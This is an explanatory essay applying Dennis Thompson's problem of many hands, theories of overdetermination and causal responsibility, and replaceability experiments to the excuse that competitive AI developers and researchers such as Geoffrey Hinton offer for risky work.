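# The problem of many hands and individual responsibility in competitive AI development

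## The problem of many hands and the excuse from competition

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, named the problem in 1980. He was writing about government officials, but other scholars have since applied his analysis to fields as different as city planning and computing. It also fits artificial intelligence well, because researchers, engineers, executives, investors and suppliers all contribute to a large AI model, and the company that releases it is usually one of several building similar models.

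Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, compete hard with one another. Their executives often defend taking a risk by saying that a rival would have gone ahead if they had held back. The excuse from competition is the claim that rivalry between developers removes or lessens the blame for what each of them does. Whether the excuse succeeds depends on what makes a person responsible, so Thompson's account of responsibility comes first.

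### Blaming the leader and blaming the organisation

Philosophers in the 1970s wrote a good deal about "dirty hands", the question of whether public office may require a person to do what would be wrong in private life. Thompson thought they had pictured the wrong kind of official, a leader who gathers the facts, agonises and acts alone. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), a reprint of his original article, he wrote that so many officials in a modern state contribute in so many ways that it is hard "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

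People usually try to avoid this difficulty in one of two ways, both of which Thompson rejected in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). One is to blame the person at the top of the chain of command. This is unfair when that person could not have prevented what happened, and it is often an empty gesture. The leader announces that he "takes responsibility" but suffers little for it, and the search for the people whose actions led to the outcome tends to stop there, as Thompson observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014).

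Another response is to blame the organisation and nobody in it. An organisation can pay compensation and change its rules without anyone having to single out a clerk. But if the organisation alone is to blame, its members are either all equally guilty or all innocent, so the engineer who objected in writing is judged the same as the manager who overruled her. People still bear the penalty, because they lose money or jobs when a company pays a fine. Thompson does not object to fining companies. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the fullest of his later treatments, he objects to holding *only* organisations responsible. His reasons are practical as well as moral, since a penalty that misses the people who could have acted differently gives them little reason to do so next time.

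### Thompson's two tests

Thompson replaces them with personal responsibility, based on two conditions that a wide range of moral theories share. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as something they did or failed to do was a cause of it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He calls these causal and volitional responsibility. The causal test is only a threshold, but the volitional test allows for degrees, so one official can be more to blame than another for the same disaster.

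Under the standard causal test, a person is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened but for their conduct. Thompson adds two qualifications. First, being a cause does not make someone the main cause or responsible for all of the harm. To single out one contributor as important, a critic must also consider what people were entitled to expect of him. An oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the crew on the rig and still deserve a prominent place in the account of it if he neglected his duty. Second, a person can count as a cause of something that would have happened anyway. Otherwise, each of several people willing to do the same thing could point to the next, and nobody would be responsible.

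Ignorance excuses a person only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. For Thompson, an executive need not have foreseen the particular blunder to be responsible for it. It is enough that he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for example because there was a strong incentive to finish a job as fast as possible, which raises the risk to safety. An AI executive who says that rivals set the pace admits to knowing about pressure that makes careless work likely, and so can hardly excuse that work by saying that nobody foresaw it.

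The excuse from competition relies most heavily on a claim of compulsion. When officials say "I had no choice", Thompson advises against taking them literally, because they usually mean that they did not choose their range of options. His model is Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain chose to jettison the cargo, even though he did not choose the storm, and anyone who praises or blames him should consider the alternatives he really had. Limited options therefore do not remove responsibility, but whoever is judging must say which options were open. Thompson applies this reasoning to the American regulators of offshore drilling. Perhaps they had to let the oil companies drill in deep water, but they had the authority to insist on more spending on safety, in proportion to the added risk. Similarly, we can ask an AI company that says it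 had to stay in the market whether it had to release this model in this month, with this much testing.

It is harder to settle how much to expect of someone in a difficult position. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Thompson's collected essays highlights his "reasonable bureaucrat standard", which measures people by what an average official could have accomplished in the circumstances. The standard is humane, but it has a weakness in any trade where everyone has grown used to bad practice, because that lowers the average.

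### Describing the outcome exactly

In April 2010 a rig drilling for BP exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Thompson argues that the question of who caused the environmental harm may have no answer, because on a strict test no single person's conduct was a cause of anything so large. But it is possible to identify who failed to take the usual safety precautions in drilling the well. A national commission found that managers had approved riskier pipes and casings than BP's own standards called for. Halliburton, a contractor, had carried out a cementing procedure with known flaws. Supervisors had ignored early warnings about key equipment, and Transocean, which operated the rig, had skipped a certification that might have caught the faults. Many of these decisions saved the companies time and money.

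Thompson compares this with the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame. The most prominent failure in its report was a "failure of imagination", and on management the commission wrote that information "was not shared" and that analysis "was not pooled". Because these sentences don't identify who failed to share or pool it, someone who wanted to reform the agencies could not tell which office to change.

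"The AI race" is a similarly vague description, and it may be impossible to name anyone responsible for the race. But particular people decided how many days a safety team would have with a new model, signed the contract, or dropped the promise. The excuse from competition therefore has to be judged case by case, because the same executive may have a good excuse for one decision and none for another she made the same week.

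Thompson acknowledges that assigning blame precisely to individuals has a limit. Even if a critic identifies who was responsible for every small lapse, the blame those people deserve adds up to less than the scale of the disaster seems to call for. Thompson addresses this shortfall with a forward-looking "design responsibility", under which named people answer for monitoring and repairing an organisation's structure.

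### Three excuses and a justification

Suppose a company cuts short its safety tests of a new model and releases it, and the model does harm. The head of the company might say, "If we hadn't released it, someone else would have released one like it." This is the replacement excuse, which Thompson calls the excuse from alternative cause. She might also say that competition left her no choice, which is the compulsion excuse, or that her company's part in the outcome was too small to matter, which is the small-share excuse.

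In conversation, people treat these three excuses as one, but each needs different facts to support it. The replacement excuse depends on a forecast of what rivals would have done, the compulsion excuse on what the company could have done instead, and the small-share excuse on how much its conduct added to the total. Replacement and small share are objections under Thompson's causal test, and compulsion is an objection under the volitional one. A company can have one excuse without another. A small firm close to bankruptcy might fairly claim compulsion even if no rival would have built its product, while a rich firm might be quite sure that rivals would build the same thing and still be under no compulsion.

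All three are excuses in the strict sense, which philosophers owe largely to J. L. Austin's "A Plea for Excuses", which Thompson drew on. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies or reduces the blame, while someone who offers a justification claims that the act was right in the circumstances. "Someone else would have done it" is an excuse, but "Someone else would have done it worse" is a justification, and a much bigger claim. Thompson's 1980 article discusses Kurt Gerstein, an SS officer who stayed in his post so that a worse man would not fill it.

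People can easily slide from the excuse to the justification without noticing. "Better that we build it than that they do" is a claim to have chosen well, though it sounds like a claim to have had no choice. Judging it requires asking whether the company is in fact more careful than whoever would have taken its place, and whether its presence in the market makes the others more careful or more hurried. Neither question arises when a company pleads that it was compelled. A company that claims credit for a wise decision also gives up the excuse, because it admits that it made a decision.

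### Hands within a firm, and firms within an industry

In AI, the problem of many hands arises both among the people inside a company and among the companies. The problem inside a company is the more familiar one. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper et al., 2022) updated the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 analysis of computer software. No one person in a software company is responsible for all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate parts, which often depend on software from elsewhere. Machine learning adds further steps. Developers train a model many times with different settings and keep the version that scores highest on some measure, such as average accuracy. If that model fails badly for some group of users, the fault may lie with the people who chose the measure, the people who gathered the data, or both.

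Outside suppliers spread responsibility across more people. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on unaccountable AI and analysed 27 interviews with AI professionals. They treat the spread of responsibility within an organisation and across organisations as separate conditions, and they found many examples of both in the interviews. One engineer imagined AI developers blaming a supplier's component, as Boeing might. Software agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add to the problem because they rely on other companies' tools. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the makers of these tools often fall outside the main categories of the European Union's AI Act, model provider and system provider.

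Unlike suppliers, who contribute to a single product, rivals make separate ones. Thompson is less helpful on rivals because the many hands he describes mostly belong to one organisation or government. Two things change when the hands are competitors.

Inside a company, an engineer who thinks the tests are too short can appeal to somebody with authority over everyone concerned, who can slow them all down together. Competing companies have no such common superior unless a government steps in, and a company that slows down alone may lose ground. This gives the excuse from competition its real strength, but the lack of a superior also counts against the excuse. A company cannot claim to be following orders, as an employee can, because its rivals have no power to give it orders and its own directors decide how long to test.

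The competitors as a group cannot take over the blame either. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be blameworthy apart from its members; H. D. Lewis called the idea barbarous in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, those who accept the idea most often have in mind nations, corporations and other bodies with orderly procedures for making decisions, because such procedures give a group something like intentions of its own. A set of competitors has no equivalent of a company's board, so either particular companies and the people who run them are to blame for what "the industry" did, or no one is.

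Thompson comes closest to the case of rivals when he discusses the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Investment banks paid these agencies to rate the securities the banks wanted to sell. An agency that refused to give a bank good ratings would soon have lost that client and probably others. This business brought in nearly half of the revenue of Moody's, one of the largest agencies, in the year before the collapse. Thompson accepts all this but still doubts the plea of "no choice". He replies that the agencies could have lowered their ratings earlier, and that they eventually did so anyway, with worse consequences for everyone.

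The reply shows that lower ratings were possible, but not that one agency could have issued them alone and kept its business while the others went on giving top ratings. Thompson partly concedes this by favouring a proposal for an independent board that would assign an agency to each new issue, so that banks could no longer shop around and no agency would lose a client by being honest.

### Two developers and a prisoner's dilemma

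In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described how the same trap could form among AI companies. If one company spends less on safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut their own spending. Once they have all done so, each holds roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with a riskier product. In the paper's terms, a company "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and "defects" if it does not. Companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else.

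With two developers, A and B, the choice looks like this. The numbers rank the outcomes for each company from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B takes care | B goes for speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes care** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 |
| **A goes for speed** | A: 4, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If B takes care, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by taking care. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by taking care. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both rush and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

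The table settles very little about blame, although it seems to favour the excuse from competition. A does worse by taking care than by rushing, but it can still take care. Whether A can plead compulsion depends on what the 1 stands for, which might be bankruptcy or a poor quarter. The table only ranks the outcomes, so it doesn't distinguish between these. It also leaves out everyone except the two companies, including the people whom a hasty product might hurt. A company does not fulfil a duty to them by showing that doing so would have cost money. The argument from replacement again depends on exactly how the outcome is described. If B is rushing, a hasty product reaches the public whatever A does, but A's hasty product reaches the public only if A rushes too.

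It is also unclear how often the table fits. Askell and colleagues assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, but admitted that there may be none, since latecomers can build on the leader's research and learn from its experience. They required only that each company expects to gain by defecting, given what it expects of the others, not that defecting is the better choice whatever the others do. Those expectations can change, and cooperation becomes more likely when companies trust each other more or would lose less if others did not match their restraint. If each developer would rather match a careful rival than beat one, the game is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same. Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, which gain from being early too, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their best guess was that regulation,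 liability and the market have made safety failures expensive for the companies. The payoffs can therefore be changed, and a company that resists rules that would change them has a weaker claim to be their victim.

### Moloch

Many people in AI call traps of this sort "Moloch", after Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a god in the Bible who demanded the sacrifice of children, and Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* made him a figure for modern civilisation at its most monstrous. Alexander uses the name for contests in which competitors give up something they all value to gain an edge. Once they have all given it up, nobody has the edge any more and the thing they valued is gone. One of his examples is a factory owner who would like to pay his workers better but cannot, because cheaper rivals would put him out of business. Nobody inside the system can raise wages in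 every factory at once, though someone controlling it from above could.

Writers still use the name Moloch, and a 2025 paper about AI has "Moloch's Bargain" in its title. The title puzzled a contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log until they traced it to Alexander through the paper's bibliography. The physicist Max Tegmark used the name in an interview about the dangers of advanced AI. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, complained that Tegmark was using folklore to explain what was really competition between capitalist firms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes a related argument that the prophets of salvation and the prophets of doom both neglect the real questions of responsibility.

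The complaint is a fair criticism of some of Alexander's readers. One of them concluded, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, that much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one". It is less fair to Alexander, who says that nobody literally believes in the demon and that speaking of the system as an agent helps people notice how far it is from being one. Carrigan's substitute, "capitalism", explains more than "Moloch" does, but it doesn't identify any individuals either.

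It is unclear whether such talk helps anyone escape blame. Nguyen and colleagues list stories that present AI as inevitable or beyond control among the conditions that defeat accountability, because these stories shield the people responsible. They found 27 passages about this in the scholarly literature but only 4 in their interviews with practitioners, perhaps because practitioners take the stories for granted.

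Other critics think that Alexander overstated the trap. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that his pessimism depends on treating people as wholly selfish, and that much of it is unwarranted if they are only 95 per cent selfish. Zvi Mowshowitz (2019), in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, notes that governments do hand out favours to corporations, one of Alexander's examples, but in relatively small amounts. Competition usually leaves some slack, and Thompson's question about open options applies there. Even the factory owner who cannot double wages and stay in business can probably afford to unlock the fire exits, and his rivals' prices are a poor excuse for keeping them locked.

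## Geoffrey Hinton and the claim that somebody else would have done it

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI models. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023).

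Hinton has since explained more fully why he does not feel guilty. In Stockholm in December 2024, where he received the Nobel Prize in Physics, he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, though he wished he had thought of safety sooner (Deschamps, The Canadian Press, 2024). A year later, an interviewer asked whether he felt responsible for pushing humanity into danger. He replied that guilty regret is for people who knew at the time that they were doing wrong, and that he had expected AI to be mainly good (TMTPost, *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt*, 2025). He added that many people had developed AI together. Science would have had to wait a long time without Newton or Einstein, he said, but AI might have come "a week or two" later without him. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has said that he does feel guilt, Fortune reported.

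Hinton's answer combines a plea of ignorance with the small-share excuse and the replacement excuse. Ignorance is a good excuse for his work in the 1980s, when neural networks could do very little, but a weaker one for his decade at Google. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked him why he continued the research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. According to the New Yorker, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". So he foresaw at least one of the dangers he later warned about, and at the time he did not give the usual arguments as his reason for continuing.

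He also seems unwilling to let companies use the same excuse now. In 2023 he called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic", according to another Fortune article (2023). By November 2026 he wanted to slow AI down, and *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reported that Anthropic's case for carrying on in case China gets there first did not convince him. Hinton can consistently excuse himself and criticise the companies if his defence is that he didn't know the risks, because the companies know them and publish warnings about them. They could use his defence too if it were that somebody else would have done the work.

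### If the excuse clears one person, it clears everyone

Thompson thinks officials use this excuse more than private people do because it is more likely to be true in an organisation, where somebody else usually could fill the post. In his reply, he therefore considers what would follow if the prediction were correct, rather than disputing it.

Imagine five companies, each able and willing to release a model that lets amateurs break into hospital computers. Company A releases one and says that B would have done so otherwise. This shifts the responsibility to B, but B could have said the same of C, C of D, D of E, and E of A. If the excuse works for one company, it works for all of them, so nobody could be responsible for releasing the model, however deliberately they did it.

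Thompson therefore relaxes the ordinary "but for" test. Following the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, he also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient act. Without the other four companies, amateurs would not have got the model unless A had released it, so A's release is a cause.

The amendment deals with overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, so removing any one of them would not have prevented it. If two gunmen fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim, the death is overdetermined. The case is slightly different if one gunman fires while the other waits in case the first loses his nerve, because the one who waited has killed nobody. Hinton's excuse resembles this second case, since he did the work and his imagined replacement did not.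 Rival AI companies are often more like the two who fired, because they actually build similar models.

Thompson's argument has a gap, because it treats "nobody is responsible" as an absurd conclusion when sometimes nobody is. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither is morally responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a choice that would have made it less likely.

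Their own account shows why company A is in a different position. They count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that held and were together enough for the outcome. A's release meets this test. They then ask whether A had an alternative that would have made its own act less likely to be a cause. The option of declining is enough, whether or not A could control the outcome, so A is responsible even if its forecast about B was correct.

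Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, reaches a similar verdict with a different argument. A chemical leak at a plant will cause an explosion unless two workers in separate rooms each press a button at the same moment. They cannot contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. Either could truthfully say that pressing the button would not have prevented the explosion, because the other did not press. Sartorio thinks that both are still responsible. Otherwise each worker's failure would excuse the other, even though the explosion happened because both behaved badly.

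Sartorio then changes the story so that a machine operates the second button, and the machine jams. The lazy worker seems responsible for failing to try, but not for the explosion. A mechanical failure can relieve a person of responsibility for an outcome in a way that another person's wrongdoing cannot. Sartorio denies that the worker's omission caused the explosion in either story, so she would reject Thompson's causal test even after his amendment. But she and Thompson agree about the excuse that somebody else would have done it.

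Her two cases also help explain why talk of Moloch and inevitability appeals to people. A company that describes its rivals as a force of nature is treating them like the jammed button, when they are more like the people reading magazines.

### Acts that make no difference

A defender of company A can still argue that the hospitals would have suffered just as much if A had held back, so perhaps A did nothing wrong and needs no excuse. This turns the replacement excuse into a justification, and philosophers have found that justification surprisingly hard to refute.

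Jonathan Glover took up the problem in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans and eats it. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no single bandit has made any of them noticeably hungrier.

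Glover thought it absurd that the new method should make the raid innocent. Under the principle of divisibility he proposed, if harm is a matter of degree and it takes a hundred similar acts to cause a noticeable amount, each act causes a hundredth of that amount. Each bandit is therefore responsible for a hundredth of a hundred lunches, which is one whole lunch, the same amount he stole the week before.

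This answers the small-share excuse well but the replacement excuse less completely. A bandit who stays at home leaves one more bean in each bowl, unless a hundred-and-first bandit would have taken his place. Some harms also do not come in degrees, since a dangerous model is either available to the public or not.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that even if an act harms nobody by itself, it may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The set consists of the acts of the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If all five companies release the model, that group is all five, and each acts wrongly as a member of it. The principle fits less well when the replacement has not yet acted, because then there is only one act and no set. Frank Jackson objected that a group's conduct may be wrong as a whole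 without any member's part in it being wrong, since no member could have prevented any of the harm alone.

In "Do I Make a Difference?" (2011), Shelly Kagan tried to solve the problem without appealing to sets of acts. He considered a shopper who wonders whether buying one chicken can affect how many chickens farmers raise. Suppose the butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and sends for a new crate each time he sells 25. Most purchases then change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so in expectation her purchase causes one chicken to suffer. Kagan thought cases like the bandits' must work in the same way. If taking all the beans makes a villager noticeably hungrier, then taking some particular bean must make a noticeable difference, and no bandit can be sure that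 it isn't one he took.

Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that this does not follow. "Noticeably hungrier" is a vague expression, and a series of steps can add up to a large change without any single step making the villager feel worse. She also denied that the calculation must work out as neatly as it does in the butcher example. Even if one person's act can trigger the harm, the chance of any given person doing so may be too small for the expected harm to outweigh what she gains.

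Her objection about the odds is the more damaging one in the case of the five companies. There is only one threshold, and A's restraint prevents the release only if the other four also hold back. If each of them independently has a 1 in 2 chance of holding back, A's restraint has a 1 in 16 chance of preventing the release. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, that falls to 1 in 10,000. The expected effect of A's restraint can therefore be far smaller than a fifth of the harm. But this calculation leaves out the influence companies have on each other's decisions. One that holds back in public may make it easier for the next to do so.

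Nefsky's later work gives A a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on such odds. She argued in 2017 that an act can help to prevent a harm without making the difference by itself, as long as the harm could still happen partly because too few people acted that way. On this view, A's restraint can help while the others' decisions are open, but not once the release is certain whatever anyone does. Companies in the middle of a competition can rarely know that the release is certain.

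### Blame is not a pie

Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that a person's responsibility does not shrink merely because other people are responsible too. He was attacking what philosophers call the pie fallacy, the common assumption that there is a fixed amount of blame for each outcome, so that every extra contributor leaves less for the others. Each of the two gunmen who fired at the same moment did just what a lone killer would have done, with the same intention and a bullet that was enough to kill. If they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, each could be half as guilty as a lone killer merely because the other fired too.

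Compensation does have a fixed total, because the payments have to add up to what the victim lost. If one person pays more, the others pay less. This may be one reason people think of blame in the same way.

The case is harder if the victim is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thought that each gunman was still fully responsible. Others think that each is less responsible than a lone killer, because his shot only partly caused the death. But even they need not believe that responsibility is a fixed total divided among the people involved. On their view, the first gunman's responsibility would be reduced just as much if the second bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf.

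AI companies that could each have produced the harmful model alone are like the gunmen whose bullets were each enough. The hundreds of engineers inside one company are more like the pair who shot the tough man, because their work was needed together. So "my part was small" is a better excuse for an engineer than for her employer.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised a way to put a number on a person's causal part. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome as

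1/(k + 1)

where k is the least number of other changes needed before the outcome would depend on that act alone. A person is pivotal if her choice alone decides whether the outcome happens, so k measures how far she was from being pivotal. If her act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Any of the six could have reversed the result, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If he wins by 11 to 0, five other people must change their votes before any one vote becomes decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. Now suppose all five companies release the dangerous model. A's release would be decisive only if the other four held back, so k is 4 and each company has a degree of 1/5.

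| Case | k | Degree for each | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company releases and no other would | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Six voters win 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Eleven voters win 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Five companies release; one is enough for the harm | 4 | 1/5 | 1 |
| Five companies release; the harm needs at least three | 2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The five companies' degrees of responsibility happen to add up to 1 when one release is enough, but they don't in the other rows, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later paper on the same measure, notes that it always lies between 0 and 1 but does not behave like a probability.

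A's degree of responsibility, 1/5, measures how redundant its act was, not its share of the blame. If a sixth company releases the same model, A's degree falls to 1/6, though A has behaved no better. Engineers find the measure useful because it shows how many failures a system can survive. If any of three components can do a job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system still works if two of them fail. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which are needed for moral judgement. Their example is President Truman, who was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To judge whether he acted reprehensibly, one must ask what else he could have done.

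They do define a separate "degree of blame", which depends on what a person believed beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Degree of blame accounts for ignorance, but not for motives or alternatives.

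The formula's result also depends on how one describes a replacement who is waiting. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if one may suppose that Billy's perfectly aimed rock would have missed, and 1/2 if one may not. Hinton's degree would likewise depend on how a modeller treated the people who might have done his work, so a precise figure for it would mean little.

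Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, tried to improve how blame is measured for groups. They start with a hundred fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten people overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes too, and the fish die out. If blame depends only on the difference each man thought he could make, each gets almost none, although the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

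They solve this by asking what the group could have done together. For each way its members might have coordinated, they multiply the resulting reduction in the probability of the harm by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of coordinating and N determines how much weight cost gets. The highest result is the group's degree of blame. It is close to 0 if the fishermen spoke different languages and could not agree on anything, but high if a low-cost system of fines would have saved the fish. Whether they *wanted* to lobby for a law does not affect the result, so long as they could have.

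They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Each member's share is the average amount of blame that member adds when the members join the group one at a time, taken over every possible order. Suppose the five companies could have agreed at no cost to withhold the model. Four of them could not have prevented the harm without the fifth, so only the last to join adds any blame. Each company is last in a fifth of the orders and gets 1/5. If an agreement would have cost half of N, each gets 1/10, and if it was impossible, each gets 0.

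This improves on the simpler formula because the answer now depends on how hard it would have been for the companies to stop together, which matters morally. It also reverses part of the replacement excuse. In another of their examples, five of the seven members of a committee vote against a bill that they all think should pass. A member who thought that each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes has a degree of blame of about 0.073, but one who put the chance at 40 per cent has a degree of about 0.125, because she had more reason to press her colleagues. Her blame would fall again only if she thought them nearly hopeless. Even a member who votes yes has a small degree of blame, 0.022, since she could have pressed the others too. By the same reasoning, a company that expects its rivals to be reckless has a stronger duty to seek an agreement or a law.

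Friedenberg and Halpern's division of the blame is less convincing. They assume that individual shares must add up to the blame of the whole group, which again treats blame as a pie to be divided. Their method would give each of the two gunmen half the blame of a lone killer. If the three largest of the five companies could have secured a law binding all five, the method would give each of them a third of the blame and the two smaller companies none, although those two also released the model. The method is a better guide to who should have organised a joint halt than to how much blame each company deserves for what it did.

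### Would somebody else have done it?

So far the argument has granted that someone else would have done Hinton's work. His recollections give some reason to doubt this. He told the podcast One Decision that for about fifty years people in AI said neural networks were rubbish and would never work. In the University of Toronto's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to Stockholm*, he says he could have given up and joined the mainstream many times, and he credits his childhood with making him resistant to that. Because most of his colleagues dismissed the idea he pursued for decades, few people were ready to replace him.

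The history of particular inventions gives his excuse more support. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, the method by which a neural network adjusts its connections after a mistake, but several other people, including Paul Werbos and Yann LeCun, arrived at versions of it independently. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, which led much of the field to switch to neural networks. A Swiss group had already won smaller contests with similar networks in 2011. But the runner-up in 2012 made errors on about 26 per cent of the images, against 15 per cent for Hinton's team, so the other teams in that contest were far behind.

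"A week or two" therefore looks too short, though nobody can say what the right figure is. Even a short delay is worth something by Hinton's own account, because he regrets that AI is coming too fast for people to work out how to live with it. Many other researchers could also claim that they made only a week or two of difference. If fifty of them each brought AI forward by a fortnight, together they brought it forward by nearly two years. Their combined effect might well be larger, since one researcher is easier to replace than fifty.

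A replacement might also have done the work differently. Hinton wishes he had thought about safety sooner, and a replacement might have done so. The replacement excuse does not cover that omission, because whether someone else would have invented the technique has no bearing on whether its inventor could also have studied its dangers. Similarly, a company that cuts short its tests may be right that a rival would have released a comparable model, but it also has to show that the rival's model would have come as soon and been as poorly tested. If it says that the rival's model would have been *worse*, as Anthropic does in defence of competing at all, it is offering a justification rather than an excuse.

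The forecast can also come true because people believe it. Laboratory experiments suggest that people behave worse when they think others would replace them. If each of the five companies releases its model because it is sure the others will, they will all have predicted correctly, even though it may have been wrong for any of them to release.

### The Shell appeal

The Court of Appeal in The Hague has considered whether replacement matters in law. In May 2021 the city's district court ordered Shell to cut its carbon dioxide emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, by 45 per cent by 2030 compared with 2019. The Court of Appeal overturned the order on 12 November 2024. The judges agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, but they could not find a standard that fixed the percentage for one company. They added that the order would be ineffective for customers' emissions,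 because Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel bought from other producers, and other companies would take over the trade. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, took it to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025. The appeal judges' point about replacement bears on the remedy, because a court has to consider what an order would achieve before issuing it. It does not show that Shell is blameless for the fuel it sells, and the judges left Shell's duty in place even though they thought that others would supply its customers.

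## Experiments on people who know that others would replace them

The Dutch judges had to predict whether other companies would take over Shell's trade. Economists who study the replacement excuse can avoid such predictions by setting up a situation in which someone else in the room will do the harm, or very probably will, if a participant refuses. They then count how many participants go ahead. Their results can show when people are tempted by the excuse, and similar studies of observers can show when others accept it. But counting students' choices can't establish whether the excuse is a good one.

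### A mouse or ten euros

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in which people in Bonn could earn €10 by letting a healthy laboratory mouse die. Participants first watched a video of mice dying in gas. The mice were left over from research and the laboratories would otherwise have killed them, so each refusal saved a mouse. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46.0 per cent) took the money. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained for ten rounds over how to divide €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 26 (72.2 per cent) were willing at least once to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

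Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, 2020) pointed out that the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders had ten chances to give in. They ran their own version with 666 students in Zurich. Participants could get up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they took any money, the experimenters withheld a 60-franc donation that would have paid for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some participants made the decision once and others ten times, with or without a market. The table gives the share who were willing at least once to accept 10 francs or less.

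| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **No market** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Market** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Repetition made a large difference, but the market made no significant difference when the number of rounds was the same. Many participants kept to a higher standard in some rounds than in others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that this may be moral licensing, in which people treat a good deed as permission for a later bad one. AI companies also face the same decision repeatedly, because they release one model after another.

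Neither of these markets tested the replacement excuse, though. When only two people bargain, either can save the mouse or the donation by refusing, so neither can say that refusing would have been pointless.

### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech (2017) ran an experiment in which no one could guarantee a mouse's survival by refusing money. (The published version, from 2020, has Thomas Neuber as a third author.) They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each person chose privately whether to take €10, and if anyone in the group took it, all eight mice died. At least one person in every group did, so none of the mice survived. Overall, 58.6 per cent took the money, compared with 46.0 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone. These seem to be the same 124 people as in the 2013 paper, since the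 figures are identical.

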